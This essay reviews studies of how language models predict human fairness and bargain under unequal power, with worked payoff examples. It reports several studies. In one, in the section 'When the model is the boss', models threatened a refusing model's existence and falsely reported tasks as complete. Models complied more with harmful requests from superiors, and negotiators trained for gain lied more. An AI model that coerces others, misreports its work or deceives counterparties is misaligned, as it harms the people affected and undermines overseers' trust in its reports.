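Base models may also do better from the second round for a simpler reason. A transcript of a repeated game contains the person's earlier decisions, and base models are trained to continue patterns in text. If someone has turned down four offers, a model can predict a fifth refusal without a theory of retaliation. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the opponent, using the history or coping with unfamiliar sequences of play.

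The direction of the result is fairly secure, since it held across 23 families of models. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, is less informative because it treats the 235 comparisons as independent, even though the models were predicting the same decisions and 97 of the comparisons involved Qwen models. The people were playing against language models, although most had no reason to suspect it, and they chose between only two or three options. The study couldn't include leading closed models, whose developers don't release base versions. Among the models it did include, the gap grew with model size. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

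### Expecting people to be too rational

Rationality is easier to study in gambles because they involve no opponent and no question of fairness. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict people's choices, using a dataset of about 13,000 such problems. A typical problem might offer $45 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but many people would take the $45.

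When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take whichever option is worth more on average", while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. The predictions correlated moderately with the real choices, at 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were noisier and didn't closely match either the rule or people's choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers came closer to humans' actual choices.

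These results are compatible with the aligned models' better predictions of lottery choices, since a model can predict gambles better than its base version and still overestimate how rational people are. Liu and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show how much of the error comes from alignment. The researchers suggest that the error may come partly from the training text, since editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles.

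A second experiment helps to explain why the error is easy to miss. People and models ranked 47 choices that someone had made between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Psychologists already knew that people interpret one another's choices as almost perfectly rational, much as Dennett recommends with his intentional stance. A forecast that assumes too much rationality can therefore sound right to a human judge. Liu and colleagues propose training one model to match how people expect others to act and another to match how people do act.

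They ran these experiments in 2024, on models that are now old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave newer models many experiments designed to reveal biases in people. In tasks about preferences, more advanced models gave more human-like answers, while in tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave rational ones. This makes it hard to say that models simply become more rational as they improve. But Bini and colleagues studied the models' own answers, and a model could answer like a human without predicting humans well, or predict humans well without answering like one.

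### Between the typical and the ideal

An ideal can also shift a model's answers when the prompt doesn't ask for one. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) invented a hobby called "glubbing" so that GPT-4 would have no existing associations with it. They listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45, and gave each number a grade. Higher numbers got better grades in one version, where the prompt described glubbing as healthy, and lower numbers got better grades in another.

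GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both versions. But when the researchers asked for the first number of hours that came to mind, its answers averaged 46.7 when more glubbing was better and 36.5 when less was better. The answers did not shift significantly when the grades were missing or random. GPT-4's answers therefore had a descriptive part, which came from the numbers, and a prescriptive part, which came from the grades. The prescriptive part was far stronger when less glubbing was better, moving the answers 8.5 hours below the mean, compared with 1.7 above it when more was better.

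Their test with real concepts is less convincing. They asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and a spontaneous number for 36 quantities, such as daily hours of television, and the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of them. But 32 of the 36 spontaneous numbers were between 2 and 6, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. For most quantities, the ideal was lower than the average and often zero, as with lies told in a week. If GPT-4 tended to answer "about 3" regardless of the quantity, its answers would often fall on the ideal side by chance.

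The final version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), draws on broader evidence. According to the researchers' online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), it covers 500 concepts and 15 models, and the pull towards the ideal increases with model size and with instruction tuning. In one case study, GPT-4 played a doctor estimating patients' recovery times. Its estimates were shorter than average significantly more often than chance would explain, so a hospital that relied on them to plan capacity would have too few beds.

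### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

The glubbing experiment suggests that a model can represent what is typical and still give an answer that leans towards the ideal. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models about each directly. Its scenarios describe someone who witnesses a crime. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a family member. Six models answered three separate questions about each scenario: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. With variations in wording, this made 1,296 prompts.

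On average, the models answered that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases, and they also said they would report in more than 90%. But they predicted that people would report in only about 50% of cases, and in fewer when the witness had a closer relationship with the culprit. In one scenario, a witness sees their best friend burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but predicted that loyalty would keep people from reporting.

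So these aligned models can give a descriptive answer that differs from their normative one. The study can't establish whether the descriptive answer is accurate, since it has no data on what witnesses to these crimes did. Four annotators judged whether the witness *should* report the crime in 80 of the scenarios. The models' predictions mostly matched those judgments, but that is weak evidence of how often people do report.

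The models' answers about themselves followed their view of what is right, which may be what we want from them. Those answers don't establish how the models act when they bargain on someone's behalf. Asking a model to put itself in a person's place is a risky way to predict what that person will do. "What would you do if you caught your brother stealing?" is likely to get a different answer from the forecasting question, "What do people do when they catch a brother stealing?"

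### Describing people without being able to imitate them

Researchers often simulate a population by having a language model play one person after another, then treat the totals of its answers as a forecast. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that such forecasts can be badly wrong even when the model has the right information.

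When told to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 separate attempts. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, can't fix this. On some tasks the leading option was more than a million times as likely as the next, and recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of around 17, while the maximum is 2.

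The same thing happened with real opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people, and compared the results with surveys by the Pew Research Center. For the two distributions to match, 46 percent of the simulated people's answers would have to move to another option, compared with 22 percent when GPT-4o described the distribution of answers in one go. In a smaller test, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 percent of the combinations of person and question.

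An agent that plans by simulation would inherit this error. Suppose 40 percent of SUV drivers push at the one-lane bridge, just above the 5/13 threshold beyond which the hatchback ought to yield. If the hatchback's software simulated 100 drivers and all of them yielded, pushing would look like a certain gain of 5. The true average payoff from pushing would be −1, slightly worse than the −0.8 from yielding.

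Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from three families, and post-training made sampling worse in all three. The average error on five artificial distributions rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In another family, OLMo-2, the error grew at every stage of post-training. Further training on computer code did not make sampling worse. The models compared were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the base models weren't reliable either.

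Raters' approval of fairness may not fully explain why alignment distorts forecasts. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as learning from example answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet its sampling still got much worse. Where developers do use ratings, raters may be rewarding familiarity rather than virtue. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* reports an analysis of 6,874 pairs of responses in which raters consistently preferred familiar, typical answers. Training on such preferences would narrow a model's predictions even if no rater cared about fairness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who did that analysis, recover some of the lost variety by asking a model for several answers with a probability for each.

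Anyone who needs a forecast from an aligned model should therefore ask it to describe how people's choices are distributed rather than act them out. For repeated interactions, Shapira and colleagues recommend a base model. But even the described distributions differed from the Pew results by 0.22, and opinion survey answers are easier to predict than an angry negotiator's choices.

### The cost of expecting too much or too little fairness

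An agent that expects others to be fairer than they are is easy to exploit. Suppose it pays 60 each for products that are worth 100 if they are good and nothing if they are bad. Half are bad, but the seller describes them all as good, so the agent loses 10 per purchase on average. If it expects the seller to lie about only one bad product in five, it will calculate that 83 percent of the products described as good really are, expect to gain 23 on each, and keep buying. Over 20 purchases it would lose about 200.

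The bad purchases should lead the agent to correct its forecast within a few rounds. But aligned models did worst, compared with base models, at using the history of an interaction, so an agent built on an aligned model might correct its forecast too slowly.

An agent that expects too little fairness can start a conflict that nobody wanted. Suppose it plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with Press and Dyson's payoffs, against a partner who cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. If the agent expects betrayal and always defects, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If it had used the partner's strategy, each would have scored 30. The partner's nine defections would also appear to confirm the agent's forecast, even though that forecast caused them.

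In this game, wrongly suspecting a partner loses more points than wrongly trusting one. Against a partner who always defects, an agent that cooperates first and then copies scores 9, only 1 less than if it had defected throughout. Trying cooperation is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 17 chance, about 6 percent, that the partner will reciprocate. That holds only if the agent responds to the first round's result, since one that kept cooperating out of faith in its partner would score 0. At the bridge, even a single trial is dangerous, because overestimating an SUV driver's fairness once can cause a collision.

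## What do language-model agents do when the other side is stronger?

A negotiator that predicts well should settle for less when the other side has a better fallback or more time, and hold out for more when it has the advantage. Language models don't do this reliably. They miss some bargaining advantages and adjust only partly for others, but they also yield to agents whose only advantage is a job title.

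### Fallbacks and deadlines

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People who had negotiated over the same house in an earlier experiment typically settled on $230,000, midway between the two limits. The models' median prices were lower, at $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

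To measure how each side made concessions, the researchers fitted a curve to its offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe someone who holds firm, gives ground and then holds firm again. The *anchor*, d, is the price at the centre of the curve. The total movement is twice b, while a sets how quickly the offers move and c sets when. *Burstiness* is a × b, with both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and measures how fast a negotiator concedes at the fastest point. *Rigidity* is

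1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

where T is the number of rounds and 1.32/|a| is how many rounds the main burst of concessions lasts. In a six-round negotiation, a pace of 0.5 gives a rigidity of 0.56. A pace of 1 gives 0.78, because the negotiator holds still for more of the time.

Shah and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to make one or both sides strong or weak. A strong seller had another serious buyer and no need to hurry, for example, while a weak buyer had young children, an impatient wife and no other house in view. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had a description of the house and the prices of similar ones:

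| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

Prices should be higher when the seller is strong or the buyer is weak than when the seller is weak or the buyer is strong. GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved slightly in that direction. Negotiations with GPT-4o-mini always ended at the buyer's ideal price, and those with GPT-4.1-nano almost always ended at the seller's. With o4-mini, the house sold for nearly $9,000 more when the buyer was strong than when the seller was. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest (a burstiness of 0.58) when it had the advantage.

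GPT-4.1-nano was the only model whose rigidity changed sensibly with its position. It was more rigid when strong (0.71) than when weak (0.54). But without the description of the house, the pattern reversed, with rigidity at 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak.

The experiment is a less direct test of leverage than it seems, because the two price limits were the same in every scenario. A seller with a rival buyer waiting would normally have a higher minimum than one who is desperate to sell, but here both had a minimum of $225,000. If those limits are the disagreement points, the Nash bargaining solution is always $230,000, and only the difference in urgency gives either side a reason to depart from it. The buyers' prompts also named $225,000 as a target, which may explain why so many buyers anchored there. Neither point justifies ending up at the extremes, but both make it harder to tell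 whether the models overlooked leverage or followed the numbers they were given.

The human negotiators played only the version without power differences, so we can't tell how much better people would have done when one side was stronger. The models were also small ones from 2024 and 2025, and each negotiated only with itself.

### Patience

Liang and Xu (2026) tested urgency more cleanly, and with newer models, in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the number of units and the total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The two sides had ten rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed.

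Each side had a *discount factor*, δ, that set how much it lost by waiting. With a factor of 0.9, a deal is worth 90 percent as much if it comes one round later. Each side knew both factors.

The game theory of alternating offers shows why patience is a form of power. Leave aside the hidden demand, and suppose the buyer keeps a share x of the gains when it makes the offer, while the seller keeps y when it makes the offer. The seller will accept anything worth at least as much as waiting a round to make its own offer, which is δ_S × y. The buyer therefore keeps x = 1 − δ_S × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ_B × x. Together these give

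x = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B × δ_S)

A buyer with a factor of 0.9 who moves first against a seller with 0.4 should get about 94 percent. If we swap the factors, the buyer should get about 16 percent.

Liang and Xu's benchmark, a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, also accounts for the buyer's private information. Each side plays a best response given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers. In this benchmark, the buyer gets about 91 percent when the buyer is the patient side and 13 percent when the seller is. In the experiment, buyers got 71 and 40 percent. The models responded to patience, but the split moved by only 31 percentage points instead of 78. All nine models produced splits closer to equal than the benchmark's.

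This result qualifies the claim that language models ignore leverage, but the headline figure of 90 percent overstates how much. That figure is patience's share of the variation explained by the experiment's main factors, which also included the model's capability and who moved first. Together, those factors explained only about 15 percent of the total variation in the buyer's share. Some of the remaining variation reflects which company made the model. When models negotiated with themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

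A more capable model can be the stronger side too. Against the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 took 52 percent of the gains as a buyer and 65 percent as a seller, partly by holding out for longer. This advantage didn't extend to negotiations between different companies' models, where Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to flagships from OpenAI and Google. Capability mattered more for avoiding outright mistakes. The flagships never accepted a contract on which they expected to lose money, but at least one side did in 19 percent of negotiations between the least capable models.

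Liang and Xu point out that a firm could improve its results by choosing how patient its agent is, regardless of what delay actually costs the firm. In their experiment, however, the other agent was also given the discount factor that set this patience, and had no reason to doubt it. A real supplier couldn't check the number, and if every firm told its agent to announce a factor of 0.9, suppliers would soon have little reason to believe it.

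Both sides' fallbacks were zero in this study, so it didn't test whether newer models use a better alternative deal. It shows that they can respond to an advantage given as a number in a payoff formula, whereas Shah and colleagues described advantages in a story.

### Knowing the other side's limit

Information is another source of strength. A seller that knows the most a buyer will pay can refuse to go much lower. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether language models exploit this knowledge. The models bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint.

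Sometimes both sides knew each other's price limits, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither did. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit still knew the range it could fall in. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum could be from $1.20 to $2.10, and the buyer's maximum from $2.10 to $3.00.

Standard theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the *surplus*, the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. In all five models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the uninformed side got more. The buyer got 58 to 70 percent of the surplus when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got 62 to 68 percent when only the buyer knew them.

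Honesty didn't hold the informed agents back. A separate model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts and rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). Informed sellers and buyers both averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a seller whose minimum was $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were mildly credulous, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale where 2 is neutral. A second judge mostly agreed on the ordering but distinguished misleading statements from lies differently, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

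The offers explain why deception gained the informed side so little. Suppose the rice seller's true minimum is $1.80. A buyer who knows this has little reason to bid $1.30, but one who knows only the range it falls in may well start there. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides knew everything. Not knowing the limit had much the same effect as committing to a tough position. Informed agents opened more softly and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible and were keen to reach it. When GPT-5.2 could send only prices, the uninformed side still did better.

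Training changed this when Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for its share of the surplus, with no reward for deception. Training the buyer lowered prices by about 45 percent of the surplus, and training the seller raised them by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the algorithm. The buyer's honesty fell by 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72. One trained seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money by agreeing.

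When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to negotiate against itself as both buyer and seller, prices shifted in the seller's favor and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In the worst case, the negotiators lost an extra 14 percent of the available surplus. The researchers trained only this model, which hadn't shown the advantage for uninformed agents before training, so we don't know whether the same training would make a leading model exploit the information it has.

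So an accurate picture of the other side isn't enough unless the agent can use it to make a better offer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in negotiations over several issues at once. Agents told about the other side's preferences represented them accurately and early in their reasoning. But they often gave the other side what it wanted without getting something they valued in return, and the opening offers largely decided the final deal. Making agents state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

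### How a forecast becomes advice to ask for less

Many more people ask a chatbot for advice on negotiating than let one negotiate for them. If opening offers matter as much for people as they did for those agents, a chatbot's advice can weaken its user's position before the talks begin.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked models what salary a job applicant in Denver should request as an opening offer. The applicant was a junior or senior specialist in one of five fields, such as law or medicine. The question stayed the same except for a sentence in which the user gave their sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The researchers repeated each version 30 times.

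In some cases, the models recommended that women ask for substantially less than men. They also tended to give higher figures to people who called themselves expatriates than to those who called themselves refugees. Across four models, 111 of 400 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5 percent threshold. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average figures into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee." The expatriate got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 comparisons. Most users don't introduce themselves this way, but a chatbot with a memory may have stored the same facts from earlier conversations.

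Those models are now old, but newer ones give similar advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to four models, using names and pronouns to indicate the candidate's sex. All four recommended higher salary targets for men than for women with the same qualifications. The gap averaged $5,820, ranging from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

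A chatbot could arrive at such advice without any view about what women deserve. Suppose an employer will pay $100,000 if it turns down a candidate's request, and a model predicts these chances that it will agree:

| Request | If the candidate is a man | If the candidate is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 60% | 35% |
| $110,000 | 90% | 85% |

A man can expect $112,000 on average if he asks for $120,000 and $109,000 if he asks for $110,000. A woman can expect $107,000 from the higher request and $108,500 from the lower one. Advice that simply maximises expected pay would therefore have him ask for $120,000 and her ask for $110,000. This treats the employers' bias as fixed and leaves her to bear the cost, though the forecast may be accurate and the advice may be her best response to it. It also assumes that her employer is like the average one and that she would rather not take the risk,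 which she might have disputed if she had seen the numbers.

Neither salary study shows that the models reason like this. The models may just reproduce an association in their training text between women and lower salaries. Their figures do seem unlikely to be plain reports of a market rate, since a market rate wouldn't depend on who asks. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 depending on whether the employee or the employer was asking.

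A model might also be predicting what the user wants. Born and colleagues had the models rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate. The models ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men. If women on average care more about flexibility, these rankings could accurately forecast their preferences.

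Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about their own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. They add that workplaces help to shape those preferences. They cite research in which men's and women's preferences differed less once people saw how much family-friendly terms would lower their long-run pay. Preferences also explain the ranking better than the salary gap, because few people want to earn less for the same job.

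It isn't clear how much harm the advice does, because neither study tracked what users did with it. But a candidate would have trouble noticing the problem, since she never sees what the chatbot would have told a man with the same qualifications.

### Bosses and subordinates

An agent predicting what others will do should give less weight to their rank than to their fallbacks. A head chef may know more than a sous chef, which is a reason to listen, but higher rank doesn't make a bad argument better or a harmful request acceptable. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tests whether language models act as if it does.

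They gave six models the parts in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, or bishop and priest. In one experiment, one agent tried to change the other's mind on a subject such as health or finance. In another, it made a request that a model should refuse, which could be as mild as asking for a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether the persuasion had worked and whether the other agent had complied. These are the success rates, in percent, by the rank of the agent doing the persuading or asking:

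| Model | Persuasion by subordinate | Persuasion by superior | Harmful request by subordinate | Harmful request by superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

Superiors did better in every comparison, though only by 2 to 6 percentage points. For harmful requests, that gap is large relative to the low starting rates, and GPT-4.1 complied about 60 percent more often when its superior asked. The results for harmful requests are also clearer evidence of deference to rank. An agent that changes its mind might reasonably assume that a superior knows more, but expertise is no reason to comply with a harmful request.

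The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because some figures differ between the paper's tables, and human annotators disagreed with GPT-5's judgements in roughly a fifth of the conversations they checked. That disagreement would bias the results in favour of superiors only if rank influenced GPT-5's judgements.

Rank had the most influence early in a conversation. Comparisons within three model families suggest that this influence shrinks as models get larger. Further training on people's preferences made little difference in the two families where the researchers tested it. The researchers suspect that models learn the effect mostly from their original training text. Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that the models are "simply copying" the dynamics of real conversations.

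Instructions can weaken the effect. When the researchers told GPT-5 to show no bias towards authority, superiors persuaded it 1.8 percent of the time and subordinates 1.6 percent. That nearly closed the gap, but mainly because almost nobody could persuade it, whereas a useful assistant would ignore the speaker's title and still respond to a good argument.

### Senior and junior models

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) gave models a simpler task. Two models read the same film review and independently rated how positive it was on a scale from 0 to 1. They then learned each other's credentials, saw both ratings and could change their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

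When both agents were copies of GPT-4.1-nano, the one introduced as a junior trainee deferred in 59 percent of trials, and the one introduced as a senior expert and team leader deferred in 24 percent. With equal titles, they deferred in 44 and 43 percent. The copies had the same ability, so the senior title was no real reason to trust one rating over the other, although neither copy had that information.

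Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Each combination had about 500 trials:

| Titles | GPT-4.1-nano deferred | GPT-3.5-turbo deferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano senior, GPT-3.5-turbo junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano junior, GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77% | 74% |
| Equal titles | 76% | 78% |
| No titles | 76% | 75% |

Barkett concludes that real differences in capability outweigh titles, but the results only partly support this. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, deferred in about three quarters of trials whatever its title, and giving it the senior title didn't create a hierarchy in its favour. But if capability determined who deferred, the stronger model should have deferred less. With equal titles or none, it deferred just as often as GPT-3.5-turbo. It also deferred far more to GPT-3.5-turbo than to a copy of itself.

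The way Barkett measured deference may explain this. If two copies of a model give a review the same rating, neither can move towards the other, so the trial can't count as deference. Two different models probably disagree more often, which gives them more chances to defer. The safest conclusion is that a senior title made GPT-4.1-nano stick to its own ratings, with either partner. The experiment doesn't show that either model recognised which was more capable.

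### When the model is the boss

In 2026, researchers also tested how models behave when they hold the power. A model working in a simulated office needed another model to do a simple job, such as tidying a file. The other model politely refused every time, even though it faced decommissioning for refusing. The first model had no instructions to apply pressure. It could keep asking, or report the task as failed or complete.

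When the two models were nominally peers, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro made threats in 89 of 120 conversations, including threats to the other model's existence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 at most reworded the request, apart from one threat in a later run of 60 conversations. In a version where the models couldn't see the researchers' scale for rating pressure, calling the four non-Claude models managers instead of peers raised the number of conversations with threats from 109 to 166 out of 240.

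An instruction not to coerce eliminated the threats. Grok and Gemini also claimed the task was complete in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no way to report failure, and almost never did so when they had one. The researchers designed the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't indicate how often agents behave this way at work. The increase from peer to manager is more informative, because only the title changed.

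### Why a title can matter more than a fallback

A model's deference to power therefore depends on the task. In the house sales with background information, GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near the seller's ideal price regardless of which side had the better alternatives. In the film ratings, a change of title raised its rate of deference from 24 to 59 percent. Similarly, GPT-5.2 failed to profit from knowing its opponent's limit but readily threatened a model that refused to do a task.

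This may be because using a fallback takes more reasoning than responding to a title. Text is full of trainees who agree with team leaders and managers who pressure their staff, so a model that continues a conversation in the usual way will respond to titles. To use a fallback, it has to work out what the alternative is worth, how that changes the price it should accept and what to offer next. Liang and Xu's results fit this explanation, since models responded better to an advantage when the prompt included a number and the formula that used it. But nobody has tested the explanation by giving the same current models fallbacks, deadlines, private information and titles in a single experiment.

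The studies also tested models of different ages. The studies of private information and salary advice include models from 2026, and the newest models in the patience study came out in late 2025. The fallback and film-rating experiments used smaller, older models. The newest model in Vijjini and colleagues' study was GPT-5, from 2025. In that study, rank influenced larger models less, so it may also have less influence on the leading models of late 2026. In the management tests, however, titles still affected some newer models, such as GPT-5.2.

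Overlooking leverage can help the weaker party. Liang and Xu's impatient buyers got 40 percent of the gains, when the equilibrium would have left them with 13. A firm that wants its agent to press every advantage would consider that a failure, though the supplier or customer it is negotiating with might consider it fair. Responding to titles is harder to defend, especially when the request is harmful. It may also be easier to exploit, since anyone can claim to be a senior director, while finding a second buyer takes work. In the experiments on rank, the researchers assigned the titles, so we don't yet know how often a model would believe a stranger who made one up.

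## Does learned deference make unfair arrangements last?

When a hatchback brakes for an SUV that ought to have stopped, or a language model gives in to a job title, other agents can learn from the encounter. If they come to expect the same thing, they will yield too, and a habit that began with a few pushy drivers could become the way traffic works. *Entrenchment* is the process by which an unequal pattern of behaviour becomes harder to change because agents learn from it and adapt to it. The hypothesis that learned deference causes entrenchment is a chain with four links:

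1. Agents observe who yields to whom. They have to be able to tell the parties apart, by size, name or some other visible sign.
2. They come to expect the same in future. This means generalising from the SUVs they have seen to ones they haven't.
3. They yield. The expectation has to be strong enough to make yielding the best response, which at the one-lane bridge means a chance of more than 5/13 that the SUV will push.
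4. Their yielding becomes evidence for others. Other agents, or the next version of the same software, have to learn from it, and few agents can be testing what would happen if they held out.

The chain would explain why an arrangement lasts, but it would not show whether the arrangement is unfair. Drivers' habit of pulling over for ambulances sustains itself in much the same way, and hardly anyone objects to it.

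### Forecasts that make themselves true

A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail. Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for cases where acting on a forecast changes what it forecasts. A forecast is *performatively stable* if it fits the behaviour that results from using it, so that retraining on the new data doesn't change it.

More than one forecast can be stable. Suppose every hatchback at the bridge runs the same software. If the hatchbacks yield, SUV drivers learn that pushing works, and 95 percent of them push. If the hatchbacks go first, only 10 percent push. If the first batch of recordings puts the chance of a push at 40 percent, just above the 5/13 threshold, the hatchbacks yield, the next batch shows 95 percent, and the retrained model predicts 95 percent from then on. If the first batch had shown 35 percent, the hatchbacks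 would have gone first and the forecast would have settled at 10 percent. Who waits at the bridge for years therefore depends on a five-point difference that could easily be chance.

Each forecast is accurate once the cars use it, so an engineer who checked it against fresh recordings would find nothing wrong. Yet hatchbacks average −1.9 per crossing under the first forecast and 3.5 under the second. No hatchback can get from the first to the second alone, because pushing against drivers who push 95 percent of the time averages −9.25.

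Feedback can also make a forecast wrong. If a navigation app predicts a jam on the main road, so many drivers may take side streets that the jam never forms. Entrenchment happens only when acting on a forecast makes it come true.

### How a meaningless label can divide a population

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, asked whether lasting inequality could arise among agents who start out equal. Their model pairs agents at random to divide a sum of 100. Each demands 30, 50 or 70. Both get what they demanded if the demands total 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Each agent remembers what its last several opponents demanded, assumes the next one will make similar demands, and chooses the demand with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally it picks a demand at random instead.

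Suppose a share h of the opponents an agent remembers demanded 70. Asking for 30 always works, so it earns 30. Asking for 50 works unless the opponent demands 70, so it earns 50(1 − h) on average. Asking for 30 is therefore better than asking for 50 when

30 > 50(1 − h), or h > 0.4

An agent that remembers ten opponents will stop asking for half once five of them have demanded 70, and will usually ask for 30 instead. But if the other five all asked for 30, it will demand 70 itself, because that earns more, an average of 35.

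The agent's caution then affects the people it meets. For them, asking for 70 beats the safe 30 once more than 3/7 (about 43 percent) of the opponents they remember have asked for 30. So when one side asks for little, the other side does better by asking for a lot, which makes it sensible for the first side to keep asking for little.

When all the agents look alike, learned deference can't settle on particular agents. Either nearly all of them demand half, or the population gets stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, where agents demand 70 or 30 percent but not 50, and often clash or leave some of the money unclaimed. Even then, an agent that demands 30 percent at one point may demand 70 percent later.

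Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent a tag, dark or light, that had nothing to do with ability. Agents could keep separate memories of how dark and light opponents behaved. In runs with 50 agents of each kind, the outcome depended on the random starting point. One run ended close to equal division both within and between the groups. In another, after 225 periods, agents split equally with their own kind, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who asked for 30. In a third, the dark agents dominated the light ones and shared fairly among themselves, while the light agents couldn't agree on a division even among themselves. In all these runs, every agent nearly always chose the best response to its own experience.

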